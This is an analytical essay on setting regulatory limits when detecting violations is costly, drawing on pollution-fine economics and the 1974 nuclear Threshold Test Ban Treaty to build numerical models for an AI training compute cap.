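With a proportional fine, a stricter limit lowers average emissions even though fewer firms obey it. When the limit falls from 6 to 4, firms with a θ below a third cut their emissions to 4. Those with a θ between a third and a half also cut back, but not all the way to 4. The rest do not change their emissions. No firm raises its emissions to 10, because the extra pollution would add to its fine.

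Harford points out that a pollution tax is in effect a fine for violating a standard of zero. A limit with a proportional fine can likewise be seen as a tax on each unit above the limit. Lowering the limit reduces the untaxed amount, and raising the expected fine per unit raises the tax rate.

Jones's recommendation to tighten the standard when enforcement is weak makes sense with such a fine, but may achieve little. If detection halves, the expected fine falls to 1 per unit, and average emissions under a limit of 6 rise from 6.6 to 7.6. Tightening the limit to 4 lowers them to 7.2. Even a complete ban leaves them at 6.7, so no limit can fully make up for the lost detection.

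Fines can also rise faster or more slowly than the excess. *Firm behavior under imperfectly enforceable pollution standards and taxes* (Harford 1978) found that the shape of the expected penalty determines whether a firm responds to a tighter standard by polluting less or more. If the expected fine is half the square of the excess, for example, doubling the excess quadruples the fine. The firm with a θ of 1 then emits 8 units under a limit of 6 and 7 under a limit of 4, so the stricter limit reduces its pollution even though its excess rises from 2 units to 3.

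A fine that rises more slowly as the excess grows has the opposite effect. If the expected fine starts at a rate of 4 per unit and the rate falls by 0.5 with each unit of excess, the same firm emits 7 under a limit of 5 and 8 under a limit of 4. The stricter limit puts the firm further into the range where each extra unit of pollution adds less to the fine. Keeler (1990), in *Marketable Pollution Permits with Incomplete Enforcement*, finds a similar pattern in how the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) penalizes firms. Part of the agency's penalty recovers what a firm saved by not complying, and the first units of pollution above the limit save the firm the most.

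Keeler doubts that a fixed fine describes most regulation, because firms rarely disregard a standard completely when regulators make any effort to enforce it. An early White House study of air pollution, which Heyes reports, supports him. It estimated that 65 percent of industrial sources violated their limits, but only 11 percent of the time, and that excess emissions were 10 percent of the standards. Firms facing a fixed fine would have had no reason to keep their excess emissions so small. Compliance figures may be too high, though, because agencies usually count a source as compliant until they can show otherwise.

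Jones adds that the expected fine may grow with the violation even when the fine is fixed, because a large violation is probably easier to detect. But firms can also spend money to avoid punishment. Heyes describes a model by Kambhu in which the fine is proportional to the shortfall, but a firm can hire lawyers to reduce the fine. A stricter standard puts more money at stake, so the firm spends more on lawyers and pays a smaller share of each extra dollar of the fine. It then pollutes more than it would under the looser standard.

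In Heyes's own model, firms can invest in making their plants harder to inspect. They might buy surrounding land to keep inspectors' remote sensors at a distance, or add clean sections to a plant so that a random check is less likely to reach the dirty one. More frequent inspections give firms more reason to do this and can increase pollution. More thorough inspections have the opposite effect because they make these tricks less useful.

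### Violations worth allowing

Cutting emissions has a cost, so lower emissions are not always better for society. Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser explain that an efficient rule would balance that cost against the harm from emissions for each firm. Regulators often do not know what compliance costs each firm, so they set one standard for all.

*The social cost of uniform regulatory standards in a hierarchical government* (Jones and Scotchmer, 1990) considers whether enforcement could correct for this. Firms comply if doing so costs less than the expected fine, and otherwise they violate the standard. If the regulator chooses the expected fine well, the firms that violate are those whose compliance would cost more than it is worth.

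Return to the example with the fixed fine, and suppose each unit of pollution does 1 unit of harm. A firm breaks the limit of 4 only if doing so is worth at least 8 to it. Its extra 6 units of pollution do 6 of harm, so society gains from the violation. Compared with a limit of 6, which everyone obeys, the limit of 4 increases harm by 1.3 per firm but increases the firms' average gain from 21 to 23.2. The limit with more violations and more pollution is better. (A limit of 8, which everyone obeys, would be slightly better still.)

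If each unit instead does 3 units of harm, a violation causes 18 units of harm, and no firm gains more than 18 from it. So no violation is worth allowing, and the limit of 6 is better than the limit of 4.

The working-paper version, *The Social Cost of Uniform Regulatory Standards*, argues that enforcement agencies tend to give more weight to the benefits of compliance than to its costs. It suggests that the legislature restrain them by limiting their budgets while letting them keep part of the fines. On this view, a small enforcement budget can be deliberate, so frequent violations do not prove that the agency needs more money.

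This argument transfers poorly to AI. A unit of a given pollutant often does similar harm whichever factory emits it, so a violation by the firm that gains most from it is not especially harmful. But the developer that gains most from exceeding a compute cap may be the one best able to turn the extra compute into a powerful model. If so, the fine would mostly deter developers whose violations matter least.

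### When punishment also costs money

Becker and most later writers treat a fine as a transfer that costs society nothing. Garvie and Keeler (1994), in *Incomplete enforcement with endogenous regulatory choice*, note that to fine a firm, an agency has to document the violation, negotiate with the firm and often go to court, which uses money it could spend on inspections. Arguedas (2008), in *To Comply or Not To Comply?*, includes this cost in a model with one firm and a regulator who chooses both the standard and the chance of inspection. She works out when the regulator should let the firm violate the standard.

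Suppose that the firm is complying and that the fine rises faster than the excess. The regulator could lower the standard slightly and inspect a little less often, so that the firm emits exactly as much as before but now does so illegally. Inspections cost less, but the regulator has to start collecting fines. If there is no fixed charge for violating, compliance remains the better policy as long as

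*m* × *g* ≤ *t* × *a*².

Here *m* is the cost of an inspection and *t* is the cost of collecting one unit of fine. The fine starts at *a* per unit of excess, and that rate rises by *g* with each further unit.

If a fine starts at 10 per unit and rises by 2, with a collection cost of 0.1, the right-hand side is 10. If an inspection costs 4, the left-hand side is 8, and the regulator should make the firm comply. If an inspection costs 20, the left-hand side is 40, and the regulator should tolerate violations. Expensive detection here favours a stricter written standard with less inspection. When fines cost nothing to collect, the best standard in Arguedas's model is zero, for the same reason that Hatcher and Nøstbakken's fishery did well with a tiny quota.

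Her answer changes if the regulator can also choose how the fine depends on the size of the violation. The regulator can then achieve any given level of emissions more cheaply with a standard that the firm obeys than with one that it violates. The best fine is proportional to the excess emissions. The best standard is looser than it would be if inspections were free, as Sutinen and Andersen also found for fisheries.

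To see why, suppose that each unit of pollution does 4 units of harm and that the only firm has a θ of 1. If inspections were free, the regulator would set a limit of 6, where another unit would be worth 4 to the firm. Let the fine be 20 per unit of excess. To make the firm obey a limit *L*, the regulator needs a detection probability of (10 − *L*)/20, so loosening the limit by one unit lowers the required probability by 0.05. If detection costs *k* per unit of probability, this saves *k*/20, and the best limit is

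*L* = 6 + *k*/20.

At a *k* of 20, the best limit is 7 and the best detection probability is 0.15. At a *k* of 40, the best limit is 8 and the best detection probability is 0.10. At 80, the regulator should abandon the limit. The fishery regulator had little reason to loosen the quota until enforcement collapsed, but here the limit loosens steadily as *k* rises. A fine ten times as large would make the adjustment a tenth as large.

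### Strict standards need larger enforcement budgets

Immordino and Pagano (2003), in *Legal Standards, Enforcement and Corruption*, treat strict standards and enforcement as complements, meaning that more of one makes the other more useful. In their model, all firms are alike and follow Becker's rule, and the penalty cannot exceed what a firm owns.

Like a stricter cap, a stricter standard requires a higher detection probability. Each extra inspector adds less to that probability than the one before, so the budget has to grow faster than the cost of compliance. For example, if the maximum penalty is 100 and a budget of *E* gives a detection probability of *E*/(*E* + 10), the four standards below require these budgets.

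| Cost of meeting the standard | Detection probability needed | Enforcement budget |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| 40 | 0.4 | 6.7 |
| 60 | 0.6 | 15 |
| 80 | 0.8 | 40 |

As in the fishery, a government that cares about public welfare therefore loosens the standard when detection becomes less effective. Richer countries can afford stricter standards. Inspectors who take bribes deter fewer violations, so corruption has the same effect as poor detection, and more corrupt countries should choose looser standards.

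Immordino and Pagano compare these predictions with international data on environmental regulation. Standards are stricter in richer countries and looser in more corrupt ones. An earlier version of their paper, *Design and Enforcement of Legal Standards*, also finds that countries with stricter standards devote more resources to enforcing them.

The corruption result counts against a rival theory, in which self-interested officials write strict rules so that firms will pay bribes to get around them. Djankov and colleagues had found evidence consistent with that theory in rules about starting a business, which were stricter in more corrupt countries, but environmental rules are less strict in those countries.

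These correlations could have other explanations, however. People in rich countries may want cleaner air and water, and would demand stricter rules even if enforcement cost the same everywhere. None of the comparisons isolates the effect of a change in the cost of detection, which is what someone setting a compute cap would want to know. If the pattern does reflect enforcement, a single international cap would be hardest to enforce in the countries with the least money and the most corrupt officials.

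### Keeping inspectors motivated

All these models assume that inspectors carry out their planned inspections. But if nearly everyone complies, inspectors who never find anything have little reason to keep looking, and firms that notice may start to cheat. Boyer, Lewis and Liu (2000), in *Setting standards for credible compliance and law enforcement*, therefore ask how to choose a standard that gives firms a reason to take care and enforcers a reason to detect violations.

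A simple inspection game, which is not their own model, illustrates the difficulty. An inspection costs the agency 2 and finding a violation is worth 10 to it, so it has no reason to inspect unless at least 20 percent of firms are cheating. If firms, like the developer in the earlier example, gain 30 by cheating and face a fine of 100, then in equilibrium 20 percent of them cheat and each has a 30 percent chance of being inspected.

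Doubling the fine does not reduce cheating in this game. A 15 percent chance of inspection would then be enough to deter firms, so the agency would inspect half as often, and 20 percent of firms would still cheat. Doubling the cost of an inspection would raise cheating to 40 percent, because the agency would not find inspections worthwhile unless it expected at least that much cheating.

A stricter standard gives firms more to gain by cheating, but it may also make each violation more serious and so more worth finding. Boyer and colleagues conclude that the standard should depart somewhat from the point where the benefit of extra care equals its cost, because this lowers enforcement costs. When the law fixes the penalty, adjusting the standard can partly substitute for adjusting the fine. Once the standard is well chosen, the largest possible fine may make society worse off.

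A 20 percent cheating rate might be acceptable for a minor pollutant, but not for training runs that could cause a catastrophe. An agency enforcing a compute cap would have to keep inspecting even after years without finding a violation. A law could require a fixed number of inspections, or the agency could reward staff for the quality of their checks.

### The penalty for exceeding a compute cap

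A law that shut down any developer who exceeded a compute cap would resemble the fixed fine. A developer who had decided to break the cap could train the largest model it was able to without facing a heavier punishment, so it would have no reason to stop just above the cap. A stricter cap would lead more developers to break it. But if larger runs are easier to detect, the expected penalty rises with the size of the run even though the punishment is the same.

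Average emissions are also the wrong measure if the danger comes from the largest models. Suppose that in the invented example the limit is 6 and only emissions above 8 are dangerous. Under any of the three kinds of fine in the table, no firm emits more than 8. Now suppose the detection probability halves.

| Expected fine | Largest emissions before | Largest emissions after | Change of limit that brings them back to 8 or less |
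|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, at 8 | 6 | 10 | Loosen it to 7.2 |
| Proportional, at 2 per unit of excess | 8 | 9 | None |
| Half the square of the excess | 8 | 8.7 | Tighten it to 4 |

The same loss of detection can therefore make the best limit looser, stricter or no different, depending only on how the expected fine grows. With the proportional fine, half the firms now emit more than 8, and changing the limit would not stop them. The regulator would have to restore detection or raise the fine.

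Loosening the limit works in the fixed-fine case only because the danger begins above 7.2. If it began at 7, some firms would violate any limit low enough to be safe, and those firms would emit 10. The regulator would again need better detection or a larger fine.

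## The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests

A 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed underground tests of any size. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits underground weapon tests with a yield, or energy release, above 150 kilotons. (A kiloton is the energy released by a thousand tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb yielded about 13 kilotons.) Each country had to estimate the size of the other's explosions from vibrations thousands of kilometres away, and, unlike a pollution regulator, neither could fine the other for exceeding the limit.

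Documents that the American government has since released suggest that the 150-kiloton limit had more to do with what the two countries still wanted to test than with the smallest explosion each could reliably detect.

### Why 150 kilotons

In March 1974 Lodal and Sonnenfeldt, two advisers to Secretary of State Henry Kissinger, sent him a memo titled *Threshold Test Ban and Your Moscow Trip*. They thought a major attraction of such a ban was that its limit could fit both what the United States could verify and "the level of testing we wish to continue". They advised him to propose either no number or a very high one, such as a seismic magnitude of 5.75, which in hard rock meant about 140 kilotons. They also warned that such a high limit would be an "international laughing matter" unless the parties committed to lowering it.

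The weapons agencies wanted about the same level. The Department of Defense and Atomic Energy Commission, in *DoD and AEC Position on Threshold Test Ban* (1974), proposed a limit of magnitude 5.8 and insisted on being able to modernize American nuclear forces and certify deployed weapons. Kissinger (1974), in *National Security Decision Memorandum 256*, set a minimum of 100 kilotons and told the agencies to plan to finish all essential tests above that level before the ban began. By June, according to the State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting*, the provisional American figure was 150 kilotons.

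Measurement came up mainly as an argument against a much higher limit. Kissinger told the meeting that a limit of 500 kilotons would mean little if estimates could be wrong by a factor of 1.5 to 2. He also rejected a Soviet proposal for a quota of medium-sized tests, because the Soviets could set off several devices at once. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger said the difference between 75 and 150 kilotons was not very large for the United States, and a lower limit might even favour it. In the released text, nobody argues that 150 kilotons was the lowest limit they could verify. The evidence is incomplete because the government has withheld several lines about weapons, and a paragraph on verification in Lodal and Sonnenfeldt's memo.

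Timerbaev (2007), a Soviet negotiator, recalls in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* that the Soviet weapons ministries wanted to keep one or two tests of more than a megaton (1,000 kilotons), three or four of 500 kilotons, and so on for smaller yields. His delegation set the idea aside partly because it would have required stricter monitoring than Moscow would accept. He also repeats an American official's story that Kissinger and the Soviet foreign minister had settled on 200 kilotons before President Nixon lowered the figure at the Moscow summit. The minutes cast doubt on this story, since 150 kilotons was already the American figure before the summit. In the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* from Moscow, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev accepts 150 as "a big concession" and presses for a total ban.

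The limit was fairly easy to accept because, as Timerbaev writes, both countries had essentially finished developing their most powerful warheads. The ban on larger tests was not due to start until 31 March 1976, and Schlesinger said that the Atomic Energy Commission would concentrate on those tests until then. A compute cap announced two years ahead would give developers the same reason to hurry. The treaty also did nothing to reduce the number of tests or prevent new types of warhead, so the two countries' compliance is weak evidence that they would have obeyed a demanding limit.

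### Estimating a yield

Seismologists estimate a yield by first calculating the explosion's magnitude from the size of a particular wave on a seismogram, corrected for distance and local conditions. They then convert the magnitude to kilotons using past explosions of known yield. A small error in magnitude produces a large error in yield. By Lodal and Sonnenfeldt's figures for hard rock, a magnitude of 4.5 corresponds to 5 kilotons and a magnitude of 5.75 to 140 kilotons, 28 times as much. At that rate, an error of 0.3 in the magnitude changes the estimated yield by a factor of about 2.2.

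Differences in rock cause one such error. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), by the Office of Technology Assessment, an advisory office of the US Congress, explains that seismologists had worked out the conversion mainly for the Nevada test site. Hot rock beneath Nevada absorbs much of an explosion's energy, while the cold, solid rock beneath the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan transmits it strongly. Without a correction, Soviet tests look much larger than they were. This error is systematic, meaning that it pushes every estimate in the same direction, while other errors are random and vary from test to test.

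In the 1980s the government usually described its estimates as accurate to a factor of two. For a test estimated at 150 kilotons, that means a 95 percent chance that the true yield is between 75 and 300 kilotons. The extremes are unlikely, and more than half of all estimates of a 150-kiloton explosion should fall between 118 and 190.

These error bands led to a dispute over whether the Soviet Union was cheating. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) accused it of violations, and in 1987 the Reagan administration told Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation". About 10 of the more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had central estimates above 150 kilotons, depending on the method, but the same methods put about as many American tests over the limit. If a country tests repeatedly at exactly 150 kilotons, about half of the estimates should be higher.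 The Office of Technology Assessment reports that statistical studies found the pattern of Soviet tests consistent with compliance. This is strong evidence against systematic cheating, though it doesn't prove that every test complied.

Defense Department officials told senators that a Soviet test estimated at 150 kilotons might have been 300. The Office of Technology Assessment considered this misleading. If estimates have a factor-of-two uncertainty, a 300-kiloton explosion has less than a 1 in 40 chance of being estimated at 150 kilotons or less, and the chance of this happening for three such explosions is about 1 in 64,000.

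Those odds are less reassuring once someone has to make an accusation. Suppose the United States accused the Soviet Union only when an estimate exceeded 300 kilotons, to avoid accusing it over a legal test. A single 300-kiloton test would then go unchallenged half the time. If the errors are random and independent, five such tests would all go unchallenged 1 time in 32, so a weapons programme that needs a series of large tests is still likely to be caught.

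Monitors could reduce the error without changing the limit. Three independent methods, each accurate to a factor of two, are together accurate to a factor of 1.5. If each country also calibrated its test site with explosions of known yield, the factor could fall to about 1.3. The treaty provided for an exchange of such data, but only once both countries had ratified it, and the US Senate withheld its consent partly because it doubted the yield estimates. (The original treaty also gave neither side a way to check the other's data.)

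The Reagan administration preferred to measure yields at the test site. In its CORRTEX method, technicians lower a cable into a hole beside the bomb, and the speed at which the shock wave crushes the cable indicates the yield. This was also accurate to a factor of about 1.3, but it required foreign staff and equipment at the site for every test measured. The treaty entered into force in December 1990. According to the Arms Control Association, its means of verification include on-site inspection, shock-wave measurements and seismic monitoring.

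### The detectability floor

The Office of Technology Assessment also asked how low a limit the United States could verify if the Soviet Union tried to hide its tests.

| Yield | Monitoring | Judgement in 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10 kilotons | Seismic stations outside the Soviet Union, plus other national means such as satellites | Verifiable with high confidence |
| From 1–2 to 10 kilotons | Stations throughout the Soviet Union, special rules for large chemical explosions, and restrictions on testing in cavities | Most experts thought a limit of about 5 verifiable; opinions ranged from 1 to 10 |
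| Below 1–2 kilotons | An extensive network inside the Soviet Union | No convincing evidence that monitors could identify hidden tests |

Detecting the signal was relatively easy. Instruments in Norway clearly recorded a Soviet explosion of a quarter of a kiloton from 3,800 kilometres away. But a country could muffle a test by setting it off in a large underground cavity, which can make the low-frequency signal 70 times smaller. A country might be able to secretly dig a cavity big enough for a bomb of a few kilotons, but not for one of 10 kilotons. The muffled signal from the smaller bomb would resemble an ordinary blast in a mine or quarry.

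The detectability floor is the size below which a violation is unlikely to be found. It depends on the monitoring and on how hard the violator tries to hide. For an unconcealed Soviet test, the floor was below 1 kiloton. For a concealed one, it was at most 10 kilotons with monitoring stations outside the country and perhaps 5 with stations inside. The 150-kiloton limit was therefore at least 15 times the floor in 1988. Monitoring was probably less capable in 1974, but the released documents do not suggest that the floor was close to 150 kilotons.

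Considering verification alone, the Office of Technology Assessment favoured lowering the limit in stages. The two countries could start at 10 kilotons, build a network designed to monitor down to 1 or 2 kilotons, and reduce the limit once experience showed that the network worked. Better detection would allow a stricter limit, as in the fishery models.

In talks on peaceful nuclear explosions, which the Soviet Union wanted for digging canals and extracting oil and gas, the relationship was the opposite, and less monitoring called for a stricter limit. According to the State Department's *Minutes of a Verification Panel Meeting*, American officials would accept a 100-kiloton limit without observers but would insist on observers if the limit was 150. One plausible reason is that if an estimate is wrong by a factor of 1.5, an explosion estimated at 100 kilotons is at most 150. This safety margin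 is useful only if the lower limit is above the smallest yield that can be detected.

The 1976 treaty limited each peaceful nuclear explosion to 150 kilotons. According to Timerbaev, observers could attend group explosions planned to total more than 150 kilotons, but they could attend those between 100 and 150 kilotons only if both countries agreed.

### Adequate verification

No network would find every small test, so American officials considered verification adequate if it would reveal any violation large enough to matter militarily in time for the United States to respond. By this standard, a treaty can be worth having even if a few small tests go unnoticed.

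People who agree on the seismology can still disagree about what monitoring is adequate. In *Nuclear Test Ban and Your Moscow Trip*, a 1974 memo on a total ban, Lodal noted that the United States demanded on-site inspections, while the Soviet Union would accept only each country's own means of monitoring. The Office of Technology Assessment points out that the United States considered an uncertainty factor of two adequate in 1974, and that its new standard of 1.3 happened to match the accuracy of CORRTEX. It argues that governments should decide how much protection they need before considering which monitoring system they prefer.

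After a secret test, a country still has to build and deploy the weapon, which gives its rival time to react. Monitors of a compute cap would not have that time after a training run finished.

### A limit of zero

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions, including those too small to detect reliably. When Timerbaev wrote in 2007, the treaty had not entered into force, although the main nuclear powers were observing a moratorium on testing.

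A total ban makes it easier to judge a test that monitors have found. Under a limit of 150 kilotons, they have to detect an explosion, establish that it was nuclear and estimate its yield. If all tests are illegal, any confirmed nuclear explosion is a violation, so there can be no dispute over error bands like the one in the 1980s. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt warned in 1974 that countries might breach a limit above zero by accident and that a deliberate breach might be hard to prove. They also expected the Soviets to test right up to the limit while the Americans stayed cautiously below it. Kissinger was prepared to tolerate two slight, unintended breaches a year.

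The objection to a total ban is that very small tests may go undetected. *Seismic verification of underground explosions* calls a verifiable total ban "a contradiction in terms" for this reason. *Seismic verification of a comprehensive test ban*, a paper from the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, finds that even extensive seismic networks inside a country could not identify every explosion, and leaves the question of how much risk is acceptable to political and military judgement.

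This objection to a total ban is weaker than it looks. If the detection floor is 5 kilotons, a country willing to cheat can secretly test at 3 kilotons whether the legal limit is 5 or zero. A total ban does stop honest countries from running small tests, which may give a cheater an advantage if such tests are valuable. But it also makes every test above the floor an unambiguous violation. The Office of Technology Assessment accepted that a total ban could be adequately verifiable if its benefits outweighed the significance of any undetected tests.

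A compute cap cannot be given the same clarity by setting it at zero. Nuclear explosions have few civilian uses, and even those complicated the limits on testing. The United States denied that peaceful devices could generally be distinguished from weapons, as the State Department's *Telegram 171545 From the Department of State to All Diplomatic Posts* explained in 1974, and the two countries eventually applied the same limit to both. Chips that train a forbidden model can also serve customers, run scientific simulations or train many smaller models, and banning all of this would be far too expensive. A cap therefore has to be above zero, and inspectors have to distinguish a forbidden run from permitted work, much as seismologists had to distinguish a muffled test from a quarry blast.

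Inspectors would also have to estimate how much compute a training run used, as monitors of nuclear tests had to estimate yield. Suppose the cap is 10²⁵ FLOP, and a site's chips could have performed 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP if they had run at their rated speed the whole time they were in use. If the inspectors know only that the chips ran at between 30 and 60 percent of that speed, the developer used between 6 × 10²⁴ and 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the inspectors can't tell whether it broke the cap. They could narrow the range by calibrating the site, for instance by timing a job of known size on the same chips.

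## A compute cap worked through with numbers

No published model appears to work out the best level for a compute cap when finding violations costs money. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) gives companies tradable allowances of FLOP for inference and calculates how much each would use, but its equations treat the allowance as a limit that no company breaks. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, traces how the burden of enforcement grows as more people can afford a dangerous capability, but does not solve for a cap. The closest model is in Gan (2026), *Agreements Have a Clock*, which includes costly monitoring, but the limit there is a complete pause in capability research, and the question is how long two rival countries can sustain it.

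The model below is an illustration built from parts used in the fishery and pollution models. Its units are arbitrary, so a legislator cannot use it to decide how many FLOP to allow. It can help show how the best choice changes when one condition changes (comparative statics), in this case mainly the cost of detection.

### The best cap when harm grows steadily

A developer chooses an amount of training compute, *x*, which is worth 10*x* − *x*²/2 to it. Each extra unit is worth less than the one before. An extra unit is worth 6 when *x* is 4 and nothing when *x* is 10, so without a cap the developer stops at 10. Each unit of compute also does 6 units of harm to other people, which the developer ignores.

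If enforcement were free, the regulator would set the cap at 4, where the last unit of compute brings the developer a benefit of 6 and causes harm of 6. Society would gain 8 in total. Without a cap, the developer gains 50 but causes harm of 60, so society loses 10. A perfectly enforced cap therefore leaves society 18 better off than no cap.

Now let the fine be *f* for each unit above the cap. As with the polluting firm, making the developer obey a cap *c* takes a detection probability of

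*p* = (10 − *c*)/*f*.

Detection costs *k* × *p*, and society's gain is

10*c* − *c*²/2 − 6*c* − *k*(10 − *c*)/*f*.

Raising the cap slightly lets in compute that is worth 10 − *c* per unit and does 6 of harm, a net loss of *c* − 4, but saves *k*/*f* on detection. The best cap, where the two are equal, has the same form as the best pollution limit:

*c* = 4 + *k*/*f*.

The table uses a fine of 12 per unit. Its last two columns compare society's gain with what it would be without a cap.

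| Detection cost *k* | Best cap | *p* | Detection bill | Gain from the best cap | Gain if the cap stays at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.50 | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| 12 | 5 | 0.42 | 5 | 12.5 | 12 |
| 24 | 6 | 0.33 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| 72 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −18 |

As in the fishery, the best limit is looser when detection is more expensive. When *k* is 72, the best cap is 10, which is what the developer would choose anyway, so the regulator needs no inspectors.

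When detection is fairly cheap, getting the cap exactly right hardly matters. At a *k* of 12, a regulator who leaves the cap at 4 loses only 0.5 compared with one who moves it to 5. This loss is (*k*/*f*)²/2, so it quadruples whenever *k* doubles. At a *k* of 36, enforcing a cap of 4 costs 18, which cancels its entire benefit, while a cap of 7 would still have a net benefit of 4.5. At any higher *k*, society would do better with no cap than with a cap of 4, which would be ideal if enforcement were free.

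The size of the harm can matter more than the cost of detection. If each unit does 9 of harm instead of 6, the best cap at a *k* of 24 is 3 instead of 6. If each unit does 12, even the first one does more harm than good, and the regulator should ban training altogether. The ban remains the best policy until *k* passes 24. Up to that point, more expensive detection raises the cost of enforcement but doesn't justify allowing any training. People who think large training runs are extremely dangerous can therefore accept this framework and still reject a looser cap.

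### How the fine changes the cap

The detection cost and the fine enter the formula only as the ratio *k*/*f*, so doubling both leaves the best cap unchanged. If *k* rises from 12 to 24 while the fine stays at 12, the best cap moves from 5 to 6. If the legislature also raises the fine to 24, the best cap stays at 5. The regulator then needs a detection probability of 0.21 instead of 0.42 and still spends 5.

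*Optimal Regulation and Information Institutions with Hidden Network Equilibria* (2026), a general theory paper that does not deal with AI, proves a similar pattern for regulators who audit what firms report. As inspections become more expensive, the best result a regulator can achieve gets worse, but at a slowing rate, and raising the largest collectible fine never makes it worse. In the compute model, the gain from the best cap likewise falls by 5.5 as *k* rises from 0 to 12, then by 4.5 as *k* rises from 12 to 24.

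If the regulator can collect only 5 per unit because the developer cannot pay more, the expected fine cannot reach 6 even when detection is certain, so no amount of inspection will enforce a cap of 4. The lowest enforceable cap is then 5.

In another respect, the paper's result seems opposite to the compute model's, because costly auditing makes its regulator more restrictive. The more the regulator lets firms' activities differ, the more a firm can gain by misreporting its own. A regulator who relies on audits therefore allows smaller differences than one who can learn the same facts from a certificate at a fixed price. But in both models, a regulator who has to pay for detection moves away from rules that make lying profitable, which means loosening a tight cap in the compute model and tightening a permissive rule in the paper's.

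The shape of the fine also affects how far the cap should move. Suppose the penalty is a fixed 36 for any violation, so a *p* of 0.5 is again enough to enforce a cap of 4. The best caps at detection costs of 12, 24 and 72 are then 5.5, 6.4 and 8. The cap loosens faster at first but never disappears. A developer gains very little by breaking a loose cap but still faces the full penalty, so even a *p* of about 0.06 is enough to enforce a cap of 8.

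These figures all assume that the regulator carries out the inspections it promised. In the inspection game described earlier, where an agency inspects only when it expects to find something, a higher fine led to fewer inspections and just as much cheating. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) finds the same "paradox of penalties" in a game between an AI system that solves problems and an auditor that checks it. It also cites laboratory experiments in which people inspected less when punishments rose, but the punishments deterred offenders more than the theory predicts. In practice, a heavier fine therefore probably deters some cheating, but perhaps not enough to offset a doubling of *k*.

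### When the danger starts at one level

With harm of 6 per unit, a slightly larger run does slightly more damage. Suppose instead that runs are harmless up to some level *D*, but any run above it could cause a catastrophe. The regulator then has to keep every run below *D*, including the illegal ones.

If a developer who cheats can reach *m* times the cap before anyone finds out, the highest safe cap is

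*c* = *D*/*m*.

If *D* is 100 and cheats can reach five times the cap (*m* = 5), the cap has to be 20. If detection gets worse and *m* rises to 10, the cap has to fall to 10, which widens the safety margin between the cap and *D* from 80 to 90. With perfect detection, *m* would be 1 and the cap could be 100.

Measurement error is one source of *m*. If inspectors can estimate a site's compute only to within a factor of two, as in the earlier example, *m* is at least 2. Delay is another source, because a run that should have stopped at the cap continues until someone establishes that it has exceeded it. A run that lasts five times as long on the same chips uses five times the compute.

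So far *m* has been fixed, but a regulator can reduce it by paying for more inspections. Suppose inspectors need four visits to prove a violation and make *n* visits in the time a developer takes to reach the cap. A run that crosses the cap just after a visit can grow by another 4/*n* of the cap before inspectors prove the violation, so *m* = 1 + 4/*n*. If each unit of permitted compute is worth 1 to society, the regulator should choose as follows.

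| Cost of a visit | Visits *n* | *m* | Best cap | Value left after paying for visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1.25 | 80 | 64 |
| 4 | 6 | 1.67 | 60 | 36 |
| 16 | 1 | 5 | 20 | 4 |

Here more expensive inspections make the best cap stricter, whereas in the earlier table they made it looser. In both models, the regulator responds to the higher cost by cutting back on detection. In the first, weaker detection can deter cheating only if cheating is less tempting, so the regulator loosens the cap to reduce the temptation. In the second, the regulator assumes that someone will cheat anyway and that weaker detection will let the cheater get further, so legal runs have to stop earlier.

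The second model's main weakness is that it leaves out the developer's incentives. A stricter cap gives developers more reason to cheat and to spend money on hiding it. If they hid their runs well enough that halving the cap doubled *m*, illegal runs would be as large as before, while honest developers would have lost half their compute. The formula also assumes that a run ends when it is discovered. If a government takes another month to stop a violation after discovering it, *m* should include that month.

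The regulator also needs a rough estimate of *D*. If the dangerous level might be 50 instead of 100, a cautious regulator facing an *m* of 5 would set the cap at 10 instead of 20. The safety margins for uncertainty about danger and detection multiply, so a regulator who allows generously for both can end up with a very low cap.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt superintelligence development until it can be done safely, relies on this kind of caution. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* proposes prohibiting training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitoring those between 10²² and 10²⁴. It defends these conservative thresholds mainly by arguing that nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would need. This argument concerns *D* and would justify a margin even if detection were perfect.

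### Runs too small to find

The formula *D*/*m* implies that a developer who is allowed 10 can secretly reach 100, while one who is allowed nothing can reach nothing. That makes sense for a developer who understates a declared run, because the declared run helps conceal the extra compute, but not for a site that inspectors don't know about. How much training goes unnoticed there depends on the number of chips, the power supply and the building, regardless of what the law permits.

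The detectability floor limits how much compute such sites can use. Suppose the floor is 30 units and the dangerous level is still 100. A hidden site can train with up to 30 units whether the cap is 30, 20 or 5. Lowering the cap from 30 to 5 would therefore reduce compute only for developers who obey it. Similarly, a total ban on nuclear tests would stop only honest countries from conducting tests too small to detect.

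If the floor rises to 120, hidden runs can pass the dangerous level under any cap, so neither tightening nor loosening the cap reduces this danger. The regulator has to detect smaller sites or keep unknown parties from acquiring large numbers of chips.

A real regulator would face declared and undeclared sites together. With a floor of 30 and an *m* of 5 at declared sites, the cap should be 20, even though that is below the floor. The cap is this low to stop a developer from declaring a run of 30 and secretly taking it to 150. It does nothing about hidden sites, which are too small to be dangerous in this example.

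New training methods could raise the floor. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) notes that recent algorithms may let developers spread even the most advanced training over scattered hardware. But *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance Is Likely Feasible* derives a method for detecting developers who split their work to stay under a limit, based on what cloud companies can realistically observe. It reports that the method works efficiently against a range of evasion strategies. That would keep the floor low for developers who rent their chips, but no cloud company can observe developers who use their own.

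### How large a fine developers will accept

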